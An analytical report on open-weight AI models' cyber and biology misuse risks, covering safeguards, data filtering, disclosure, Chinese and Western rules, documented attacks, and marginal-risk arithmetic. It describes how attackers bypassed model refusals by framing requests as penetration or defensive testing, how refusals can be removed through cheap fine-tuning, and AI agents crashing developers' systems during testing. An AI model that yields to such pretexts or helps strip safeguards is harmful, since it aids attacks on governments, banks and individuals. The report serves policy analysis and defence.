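Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. The company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive material and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The model still learned to find and fix software flaws. In the areas they tested, Tencent's own researchers found no significant concerns about its ability to help with cyberattacks, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*.

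There is less evidence for Hy4 than for K3.1 Pro. The accounts of its release include no score for an unfiltered version, so readers can't tell how much of the result comes from filtering and how much from Hy4 being weaker at such tasks. On the release date, Tencent said it would publish the weights, along with system cards describing the model's tests and safeguards, "in the coming days", but it is unclear whether it has. There also appear to be no published outside tests of the filtering or of whether fine-tuning can reverse it.

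### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Few users would miss detailed virology, but many pay for help with programming, which draws on the same skills as hacking. Repairing a flaw in a program requires finding it, understanding what triggers it and checking that the repair works. An attacker also has to find and understand the flaw before writing an attack. Even Tencent's description of its defensive training data mentions proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is real by triggering it.

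K3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation. Moonshot removed the hacking material it found in the later training data, yet the model's score on exploit tasks rose from 33.3% to 81%. The filter may have missed some material, but better programming and more persistence on long tasks probably account for much of the rise. If so, open models will keep getting better at hacking as they get better at programming, even if developers filter carefully.

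A model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in software than in biology. It can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds. Discovering a missing fact about how a virus behaves may take weeks in a laboratory, and a model can't usually work it out by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues consider the difficulty of collecting good training data the most important obstacle, and that obstacle is therefore likely to be much lower for hacking.

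The first large deployments of filtering thus applied it to hacking, for which it is poorly suited. Reports of the two releases say that developers removed hacking material but don't describe a comparable effort for biology. Tencent says that Hy4 knows a substantial amount of biology, though it is worse at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models. Filtering out dangerous biology from the start of training has much better experimental support, but it would have to begin months before release, and a developer that builds each model on the last one would have to train a new model from scratch.

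### What defenders lose

Tencent's list of filtered subjects includes skills that defenders use every day. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Analysts reverse-engineer malicious programs to learn what they do and how to stop them. A model with little training in these skills will be less useful to both groups. A provider can exempt customers it has checked from refusals, but it can't give them knowledge that the model never learned.

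Filtering could also leave some defenders without a good alternative to closed models. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j cites Hugging Face, which relied on open models against OpenAI's agents. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

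For now, both defenders and attackers can choose other models. The Israeli security company A Security tested how well seven models could exploit flaws planted in purpose-built web applications, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per flaw. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% per run and found every flaw at least once across three runs. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86%, at $9.54 per flaw. Each application had 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is about one flaw, and the ranking is less informative than both open models' strong results. K3.1 Pro and Hy4 weren't in the test. As long as models like these are available, filtering by two developers will do little to restrict a skilled attacker.

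Some developers are turning to the simpler protection of not publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. DeepSeek has said it may do the same with models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Outsiders then can't alter the model unless someone steals the weights. But defenders can use the model only on the provider's terms, and the model may refuse to examine the code they need to understand.

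## What developers test and disclose before release, and what governments require

OpenAI appears to have published the most thorough test by any maker of leading open-weight models of what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Most others publish much less, and nine leading Chinese companies have published specific safety results for only 3.6% of their releases. Several Chinese developers have recently started to delay releases, warn the owners of vulnerable software, or keep their best weights private. Governments still require little of companies that publish weights. The EU requires developers to test the largest models, while China has proposed export licences that depend mostly on a model's size and rank, regardless of what it refuses to do.

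### What Chinese developers disclose

An October 2026 review by the American research firm SemiAnalysis covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. Late results are a bigger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because people may already have downloaded the weights and built products on them.

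SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and a specific issue, such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. General claims about safety training didn't count. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes. This is reasonable, since a smaller model may behave differently, but a company that tested its flagship carefully and released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their percentages because they name and count versions differently.

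The review also can't show how much the companies tested in private. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, but DeepSeek, for instance, says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers run internal safety tests but withhold the details. But he found some candid reports in their technical papers, including accounts of AI agents that crashed the developers' own systems during training or testing.

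Chinese institutions also test the models. In July 2025, the research institute CAICT released safety ratings for two DeepSeek models, nine Qwen models and four GLM models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine of the 15 were medium-risk, three were low-risk and one had "controllable" risk. The other two were presumably in a higher category. But CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its published results, so they do little to help a business choose between Qwen and GLM.

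SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers, so its review doesn't show whether Chinese companies publish results for a smaller share of their models. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding is more informative because it depends less on how one counts versions. American companies have published safety reports for some major releases, though many of those reports were for closed models.

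### What the model cards contain

A model card is a document describing a model on a site such as Hugging Face. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, and about 75% had fields that the researchers class as safety-specific.

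The share of cards with useful safety information is probably lower. The researchers searched for safety-related words, and their lists for the two most common categories, information security and weapons of mass destruction, both include "capabilities". A card that mentioned a model's reasoning capabilities could therefore count toward both categories. The comparison between developers is somewhat more informative. Cards from Google and Meta contained more of the safety terms, while Qwen's usually contained few. A model's popularity had almost no relation to the number of safety terms in its card.

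The leading developers have published very different kinds of evidence:

| Developer | What it has published about misuse or safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | For gpt-oss, biology and cyber tests after its own researchers had removed the refusals |
| Google | For Gemma, safety and usage information in the model cards, and a policy on prohibited uses |
| Meta | For Llama, safety and usage information in the model cards, and a use policy in the licence |
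| Mistral | Uneven documentation, with no discussion of safety in the technical report that Cisco reviewed |
| DeepSeek | A general account of its safety work, and jailbreak rates in its technical papers |
| Alibaba | For Qwen, a usage policy that the model cards don't mention |
| Moonshot | For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hacking test with and without data filtering |
| Z.ai | No safety framework for GLM-5.2; for GLM-5.3, a list of software flaws the model had found, which the company later removed |
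| Tencent | For Hy4, its own finding of no significant concerns in the cyber areas it tested |

According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek says a separate "risk control system" solves the problem, but that system doesn't come with the weights, so the higher rate applies to self-hosted copies. The system may not work very well on DeepSeek's own service either. Researchers at the China Media Project say they needed about five minutes to jailbreak DeepSeek's models, in tests that included the company's website. OpenAI closed their accounts after they tried one of the same prompts.

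### Stating how safety changes after modification

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues proposed a standard "safety card" for open-weight models. The developer would report how the model responded to direct requests, role-play, longer conversations and jailbreaks, along with the number of test requests and the type of grader. The developer would also state whether it had confirmed by testing that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, how much effort this took and, if known, the degree to which further training weakens them. Anyone who published a modified version would have to update or replace the card, because the original results apply only to the original weights.

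A model card for Kimi K2.5, for example, could report what it cost a tester to remove most of the model's refusals, and one for Qwen3-4B could report how often the model complied with harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. Readers could not infer either figure from the original model's refusal rate. From the second figure, a bank planning to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on its customer correspondence would know to repeat the safety tests.

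Developers would fill in the proposed card voluntarily and could leave out numerical test results. In one field, they would describe the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, and a detailed answer could help attackers. Giving only the attack's general type and cost would be enough to warn other companies. People who deliberately publish uncensored models have little reason to describe the harm those models might do. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively, and they suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host the models.

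### Release choices that work as safeguards

A developer can offer a model on its own service first and publish the weights later. Until then, the developer holds the only copy, so it can still fix problems that users find. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only for 12 days. On launch day, Willison (2026) noted that the company had already promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Promising a date weakens the safeguard, because the developer must either publish on time regardless of what users find or break its promise. Making publication depend on test results would be safer.

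Z.ai used its two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights partly to deal with flaws in other people's software. Ding and Anderson report that it alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before the release. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. If the owners repair those flaws, attackers can't exploit them even by jailbreaking GLM-5.3 or changing its weights, because the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

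But this work covers only the flaws that Z.ai found and the software's owners repaired in time. An attacker can use the model against software Z.ai never checked, or against a company that hasn't installed the repair. Z.ai has also taken down its public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases, according to Colville. He sees this as a sign that Chinese developers can disclose such information only as far as the government allows.

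Licence terms are a much weaker safeguard. Meta's licence for Llama lists forbidden uses and lets the company end the licence of anyone who engages in them. Most popular models have no such list. In the survey by Chae and colleagues, 61% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use, and only 21% had a use policy that met the survey's criteria. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't restrict what the models are used for. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides such a policy. They also note that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that people could reach only through a link, and that copyright may not protect model weights at all.

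Even a well-written licence wouldn't deter someone who already plans to commit a crime. It might have more effect on companies that host models or build products with them, because they can be identified and have something to lose in a lawsuit. The developer would still have to discover the violation, which is hard when it can't see how people use their copies.

Withholding the weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen, avoids these problems because all use then passes through the provider's safeguards. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, since a company that keeps its best model on its own servers can charge everyone who uses it.

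### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. A ban would cover AI tools that generate malicious code or help it avoid detection, if they met certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that tools for finding software flaws would need a licence instead. So would the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk (2026) examined which models these would cover:

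| Condition | Chinese models covered in October 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Chinese developers lack computing power, so even very capable models may stay below the limit |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | A developer can choose a slightly smaller size |
| A place in the global top 10 | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body and allows many measures |

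The ranking could be for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, training efficiency or safety, so a model could need a licence because it was unusually safe. None of the conditions covers how easily people can jailbreak a model or remove its refusals. A dangerous model with a trillion parameters would not need a licence under these conditions if it had no top-10 ranking.

A commerce ministry spokesperson justified the controls by citing the risk that non-state actors might misuse AI to attack infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This reason fits the ban on attack tools better than the licences for large models. ChinaTalk classes the licences mainly as protection for intellectual property, which would explain why their conditions are based on how advanced a model is. Chinese analysts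 in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention preventing the outflow of core technologies.

The draft's treatment of open weights also limits what it can do about misuse. AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release, is exempt from the ban, so the millions of existing copies of DeepSeek and Qwen are unaffected. The ministry plans to automatically approve new open-source releases that need a licence. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said approval would be immediate on filing. If so, the government would learn about each release but wouldn't have time to test the model first.

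Akin describes automatic approval only for technologies in the restricted category, so a new model that fell under the ban on attack tools would apparently not qualify. This gives developers a reason to reduce a model's hacking ability before they publish it. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) advises companies to consider a product's actual functions and intended purpose as well as its technical scores, so a model designed mainly for ordinary programming might escape the ban even if it can write exploits.

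Under the draft, using a covered model through a website, app or programming interface would not count as export, but running it on servers abroad would. This might slow foreign cloud companies that want to host the largest Chinese models. The effect on safety could be mixed, because some of those companies would have put filters around the models.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership abroad, license them for foreign use or come under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The registration form also asks about exports that involve no contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Registration seems mainly meant to show the government what companies are exporting, and isn't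 a form of approval. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights while the requirement was in force, but it is unclear whether the company had to register them.

The comment period ended on 15 November. The government doesn't appear to have adopted a final version in the following weeks, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Registration continues until the revised list takes effect. An official at China's main economic planning agency said in early November that the country was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Those standards could matter more for safeguards than the export rules. China's existing AI Safety Governance Framework warns about models that bypass controls or hide their abilities, but SemiAnalysis points out that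 it imposes no duties based on what a model can do.

### European and American rules

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models used about twice that amount. If so, the EU would presume that they pose systemic risk, even though they fall far below the computing limit in China's draft.

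Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply to open-weight models too, but some fit them poorly. Protecting weights from theft achieves little after the developer has published them, and the developer may never hear about an incident involving a copy that someone else runs privately. The testing duty could help more if testers modify the weights as well as try adversarial prompts.

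The exemption for smaller models may also discourage developers from forbidding dangerous uses in their licences. A licence with such terms doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, so a developer that adds them may lose the exemption.

US rules cover few open-weight models. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if they train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Chae and colleagues note that only a few known models exceed that threshold, all of them closed. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks also left out open-source models.

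The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published their joint report on Chinese models on 20 November 2026. Their main security concern is that anyone can get models with increasingly strong hacking abilities. They cite an American developer's claim that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.ai, but the committees also cite NIST's judgement that the Z.ai model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. They add that people could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That is more than the cost reported for Kimi K2.5, but many criminals could still afford it.

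The recommendations come under five headings. The first is to build an American alternative, which could reduce dependence on China but would do little about misuse, since people can alter American weights just as easily. The second, to "know what is running", could help a company that unknowingly uses a renamed or modified model learn which safety results apply and which flaws to fix. The third, on sharing threat information and strengthening defences, could protect against attackers whichever model they use. The other two concern longer-term rules with allies and the illicit copying of American models' abilities.

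### Whether the pursuit of users weakens safeguards

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese developers keep improving their benchmark scores while American developers do pre-release testing, and that this is probably the main reason Chinese developers stay close to the frontier. If so, a Chinese company that adds two months of safety tests could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Announcement 48 may add to the pressure to release quickly for now, because weights published before the rules become final will be exempt.

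State promotion could make this worse by rewarding adoption above everything else. When Xi endorsed open source in July 2026, he also offered other countries help with AI. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* mentioned a Chinese company helping Kazakhstan build a national AI system. But a foreign government or bank can demand evidence of security before it commits to a supplier. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud service and could lose that business in a scandal.

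There is some evidence that developers respond to such concerns. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the export proposal, so the proposal can't explain the delay. The changes by Moonshot and Tencent are harder to interpret because they came after the proposal. Ding and Anderson connect them with the Chinese government's signals about AI risks, and the companies may have been more worried about the government than about foreign customers.

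Customers also care more about some safeguards than others. A bank that uses GLM wants an agent that outsiders can't hijack, because the bank would suffer the losses. It has much less reason to care whether a stranger can remove the refusals from another copy and attack someone else. Commercial pressure should therefore improve resistance to hijacking more than resistance to tampering. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, since none of CAISI's public attacks hijacked it, yet it attempted every exploit task. But one model is weak evidence, and Z.ai may have had other reasons for its priorities.

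The desire for revenue may do more than reputation to keep dangerous weights private. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies gained worldwide adoption by releasing open weights but gave up revenue. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that developers now want more of that revenue. A company that wants to charge for its strongest model has a good reason to keep the weights private, which also keeps its filters and monitoring in place. But it could still release the weights if a rival's free model started to win over its customers.

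## Misuse so far, and how much weak safeguards add to it

Hackers have used open-weight models, most often DeepSeek's, in attacks on governments, banks and companies. In the best-documented cases, they don't seem to have needed a jailbreak or altered weights, because the model helped when they presented the attack as security testing. Hackers have also misused closed models, sometimes in the same attack, so some of the harm would have happened without open weights, but no one appears to have measured how much.

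### DeepSeek in the Vapor Panda attacks

On 17 October 2026, a hacking group began using AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The American security company CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda and links it to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The targets over 11 days included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

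The group used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing that appeared in July 2026. ARTEX gives hacking tools to an external model, divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents and keeps a shared record of what they find. In these attacks, a person chose the targets and goals, and the models decided which commands to run. When one route into a network failed, the agents tried another.

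CrowdStrike knows this partly because it recovered transcripts in which the operator instructed the agents in Chinese. In one case, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the operator told them to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's own security software. Transcripts are much better evidence of how a group used AI than guesses from the style of its malicious code. It is less clear how often the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, but told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140. The larger figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike considers likely but hasn't confirmed.

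The agents mainly made the attacks faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The methods were familiar, and some relied on earlier thefts. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 file with login keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. Replacing the keys would have closed that route regardless of the model's safeguards.

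No published account shows that Vapor Panda had to bypass a safeguard. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, based partly on copies of the program that attackers controlled. In the alert, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models dominate because they are capable and cheap and have a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". ARTEX is a penetration-testing program, so its requests naturally have this framing. DeepSeek's refusal training was most likely never triggered, just as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 didn't refuse to work on exploits in government tests.

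It is also unclear whether the group downloaded the weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that the group ran models on its own computers to save money. If so, DeepSeek had no way to notice the attacks. But if the group used DeepSeek's service, the company could have detected the attacks and closed the account, and open weights wouldn't explain why it didn't. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input.

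### Other attacks with open-weight models

An attacker who used the ARTEX hacking tool against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably an individual in China, not a state-backed group. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the attacker used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the main model, alongside Claude Code and Grok. Researchers know this because the attacker left prompts and session histories in folders that anyone on the internet could open.

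Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had described similar behaviour in August. They obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek for tasks such as mapping a company's internet domains and writing exploits, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI. AI may not have caused the whole increase, since the groups may also have had more staff or new orders. TeamT5 also couldn't always tell which model the groups used.

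TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, attributes DeepSeek's popularity with hackers to its ability and its weak cyber safeguards. He says hackers also want Western models, but bypassing those models' safeguards takes more effort. The researchers had not recorded any incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run. The cost of running such a large model therefore seems to have protected K3 from misuse for a while, and its refusals probably did not contribute.

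### What providers of hosted models can see

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* reports that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity company doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

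The pretext was much the same as the one that comes with ARTEX, and it worked on the closed model. Anthropic's model-level safeguards had failed, but the company controlled the service, so it could still detect the campaign and intervene through its system-level safeguards, though late. No one can monitor a model in the same way when attackers run it on their own computers.

OpenAI has also caught hackers using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, some of them wanted help setting up software on their own systems, including local copies of models such as DeepSeek. OpenAI could see these requests, but not what the hackers later asked those copies to do.

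Providers don't catch everyone in time. CrowdStrike studied four groups that let AI agents make decisions and run commands between May and August 2026. The least skilled group used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, with 819 sets of instructions copied from public collections. Although they had a limited grasp of basic security, they broke into government and private networks, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). In another campaign, described by the security company Deepwatch, suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands on targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Claude Code normally runs on Claude models, but users can connect it to others, so a report that mentions only Claude Code may leave the model unclear.

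Counting known cases won't show whether open or closed models do more harm, because the counts probably understate misuse of self-hosted models more than misuse of hosted ones. A provider can search its own records for misuse, but investigators usually learn about a self-hosted model only if they recover files from an attacker. The South Korean attacker left such files in folders that were open from mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings, which a more careful criminal wouldn't have done.

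### Marginal risk

The harm people do with a model isn't the same as the harm it adds. Marginal risk is the harm beyond what attackers could do with other tools:

marginal risk of a model = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

Attackers who lacked the model would still have other models, ordinary hacking software and their own skills. If DeepSeek hadn't existed, Vapor Panda could have connected ARTEX to Claude, GPT, GLM or Kimi. Vapor Panda had also been hacking without such tools since at least 2021.

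To find out how much weak safeguards add, one has to compare the same model with itself:

harm added by weak safeguards = expected harm from the model as released − expected harm if it had stronger safeguards

This difference may be small even when the model adds a lot of harm. If DeepSeek had refused, a state-backed group with its own copy could have removed the refusals or downloaded a copy that already had them removed. Stronger refusals would mainly stop less determined attackers and people who use the model through a provider's service.

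How much AI added also depends on the attackers' skill, and experts disagree about Vapor Panda's. Meyers considers it a sophisticated group that gained the ability to attack hundreds of organisations at once, which would mean AI mostly gave it more targets. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", a slang term for people who depend on other people's tools. If he is right, some of the attackers might have achieved very little without AI.

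National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that the agents probably let one operator try a wider range of techniques on more targets than would be feasible by hand. But capable agents in general have this effect, so it doesn't show how much of the added harm came from DeepSeek's weights being public or from its failure to refuse.

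### An invented example

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, each at a different harmful task. A hosted model could do every task but blocks 90% of the attempts, which leaves 100 successes. A downloaded model blocks nothing but can do only 40% of the tasks, so it leaves 400. In general,

successes = attempts × (1 − share blocked) × share of tasks the model can do

The weaker model does four times as much harm here because it never refuses. These numbers are invented, and modest changes can reverse the result:

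| Change to the example | Successes with the hosted model | Successes with the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 |
| The hosted model blocks only 50% | 500 | 400 |
| The tasks are harder, and the downloaded model can do only 5% | 100 | 50 |
| Attackers can try each task ten times on the hosted model | 651 | 400 |
| The provider closes an account after three tries | 271 | 400 |

With one try per task, the hosted model does more harm than the downloaded one if it blocks fewer than 60% of attempts, or if the downloaded model can do fewer than 10% of the tasks. The last two rows assume that each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through the hosted model's safeguards, and that the downloaded model fails only at tasks beyond its ability. They show that closing accounts matters because a filter that stops nine out of ten requests is fairly weak against someone who can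 keep trying.

All the successes count equally in this example, although a single attack on a power grid could do more harm than hundreds of stolen passwords. If the worst attacks are also the hardest, the row with harder tasks may matter most. The hosted model would then be the greater danger until open models catch up.

The downloaded model's marginal harm is less than its 400 successes, because some of those attackers could have used the hosted model. Suppose everyone tries the hosted model first and turns to the downloaded one only if the request fails. The hosted model gives 100 successes. If its filter blocks easy and hard tasks equally often, the downloaded model can do 40% of the other 900, so it adds 360 successes.

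If an older open model could already do 35% of the tasks, attackers would have had 415 successes before the release. A new model that can do those tasks and another 5% adds only 45. A developer could reasonably call that a small marginal risk, but eight releases that each add five percentage points would together add all 360 successes. OpenAI's researchers raised this problem when they tested gpt-oss.

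The same arithmetic can isolate the effect of refusals. Suppose a quarter of the attackers would never get past strong refusal training in the downloaded model. That training alone would then reduce successes from 400 to 300, so weak safeguards would account for 100 of the 400. If every attacker knew where to find an uncensored copy, weak safeguards would account for none.

### How far open models trail in hacking

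UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the best public estimate of the difference in ability between open and closed models. It concludes that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

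The institute gave the models 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On longer attacks in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out. The estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests. The tests also can't show whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

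Open models that lag closed ones by a few months can still be much less capable. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate from February 2026, based on progress since late 2024, that models were becoming able to finish cyber tasks twice as long every 4.7 months. At that rate, models four to seven months ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The newest closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend, and it is unclear whether open models will make the same jump as quickly.

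The lag gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. This helps only organisations that use the time, and the Greek government body that Vapor Panda attacked had probably left its login keys unchanged for about four years.

Attackers may care more about price than about a few months' difference in ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of one of UK AISI's longest network tests, which could use up to 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vapor Panda's intrusion used 1.4 billion tokens, which at the same rates would have cost about $1,190 with Opus, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $17 with DeepSeek. This comparison is rough because the price depends on the mix of input and output tokens, and the group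 may have used a different DeepSeek model. Even so, across 200 target organisations the difference is large enough that a criminal might choose DeepSeek even if Claude never refused.

Safeguards hardly affected the institute's own work. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. The institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

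Tests of single skills can make the gap look smaller than it is in a full attack. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash beat every closed model in A Security's November test, but only at exploiting flaws planted in small web applications. A real intruder may have to find one flaw in a large system, avoid notice, and move through a network without step-by-step help. UK AISI's simulations cover more of this work, though nobody defends the simulated networks. The Vapor Panda attacks show that the models can still be useful in real networks, at least when a person directs them.

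### What a trial with novices shows about biology

There is much less evidence of actual misuse in biology. No one appears to have documented a biological attack in which an open-weight model gave important help, so estimates of the risk depend on tests and experiments.

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models first reached the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and the best models exceed it by up to 60%. But answering questions is easier than getting an experiment to work, especially for someone who has never handled living cells.

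*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested this more directly. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, one group with help from AI models and the other with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet-only group.

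The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In a pooled estimate, it was 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it. So few people completed all five tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on that measure too.

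The result counts against the claim that models from mid-2025 could reliably turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show what later models would do, since they may be better at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment or planning several weeks of work. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could need help with only one difficult step. The trial compared people with and without AI, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown how much harm weak refusals add. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group a model that refuses dangerous requests and another the same model without refusals, and substitute harmless tasks for the dangerous ones.

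### The case for open weights

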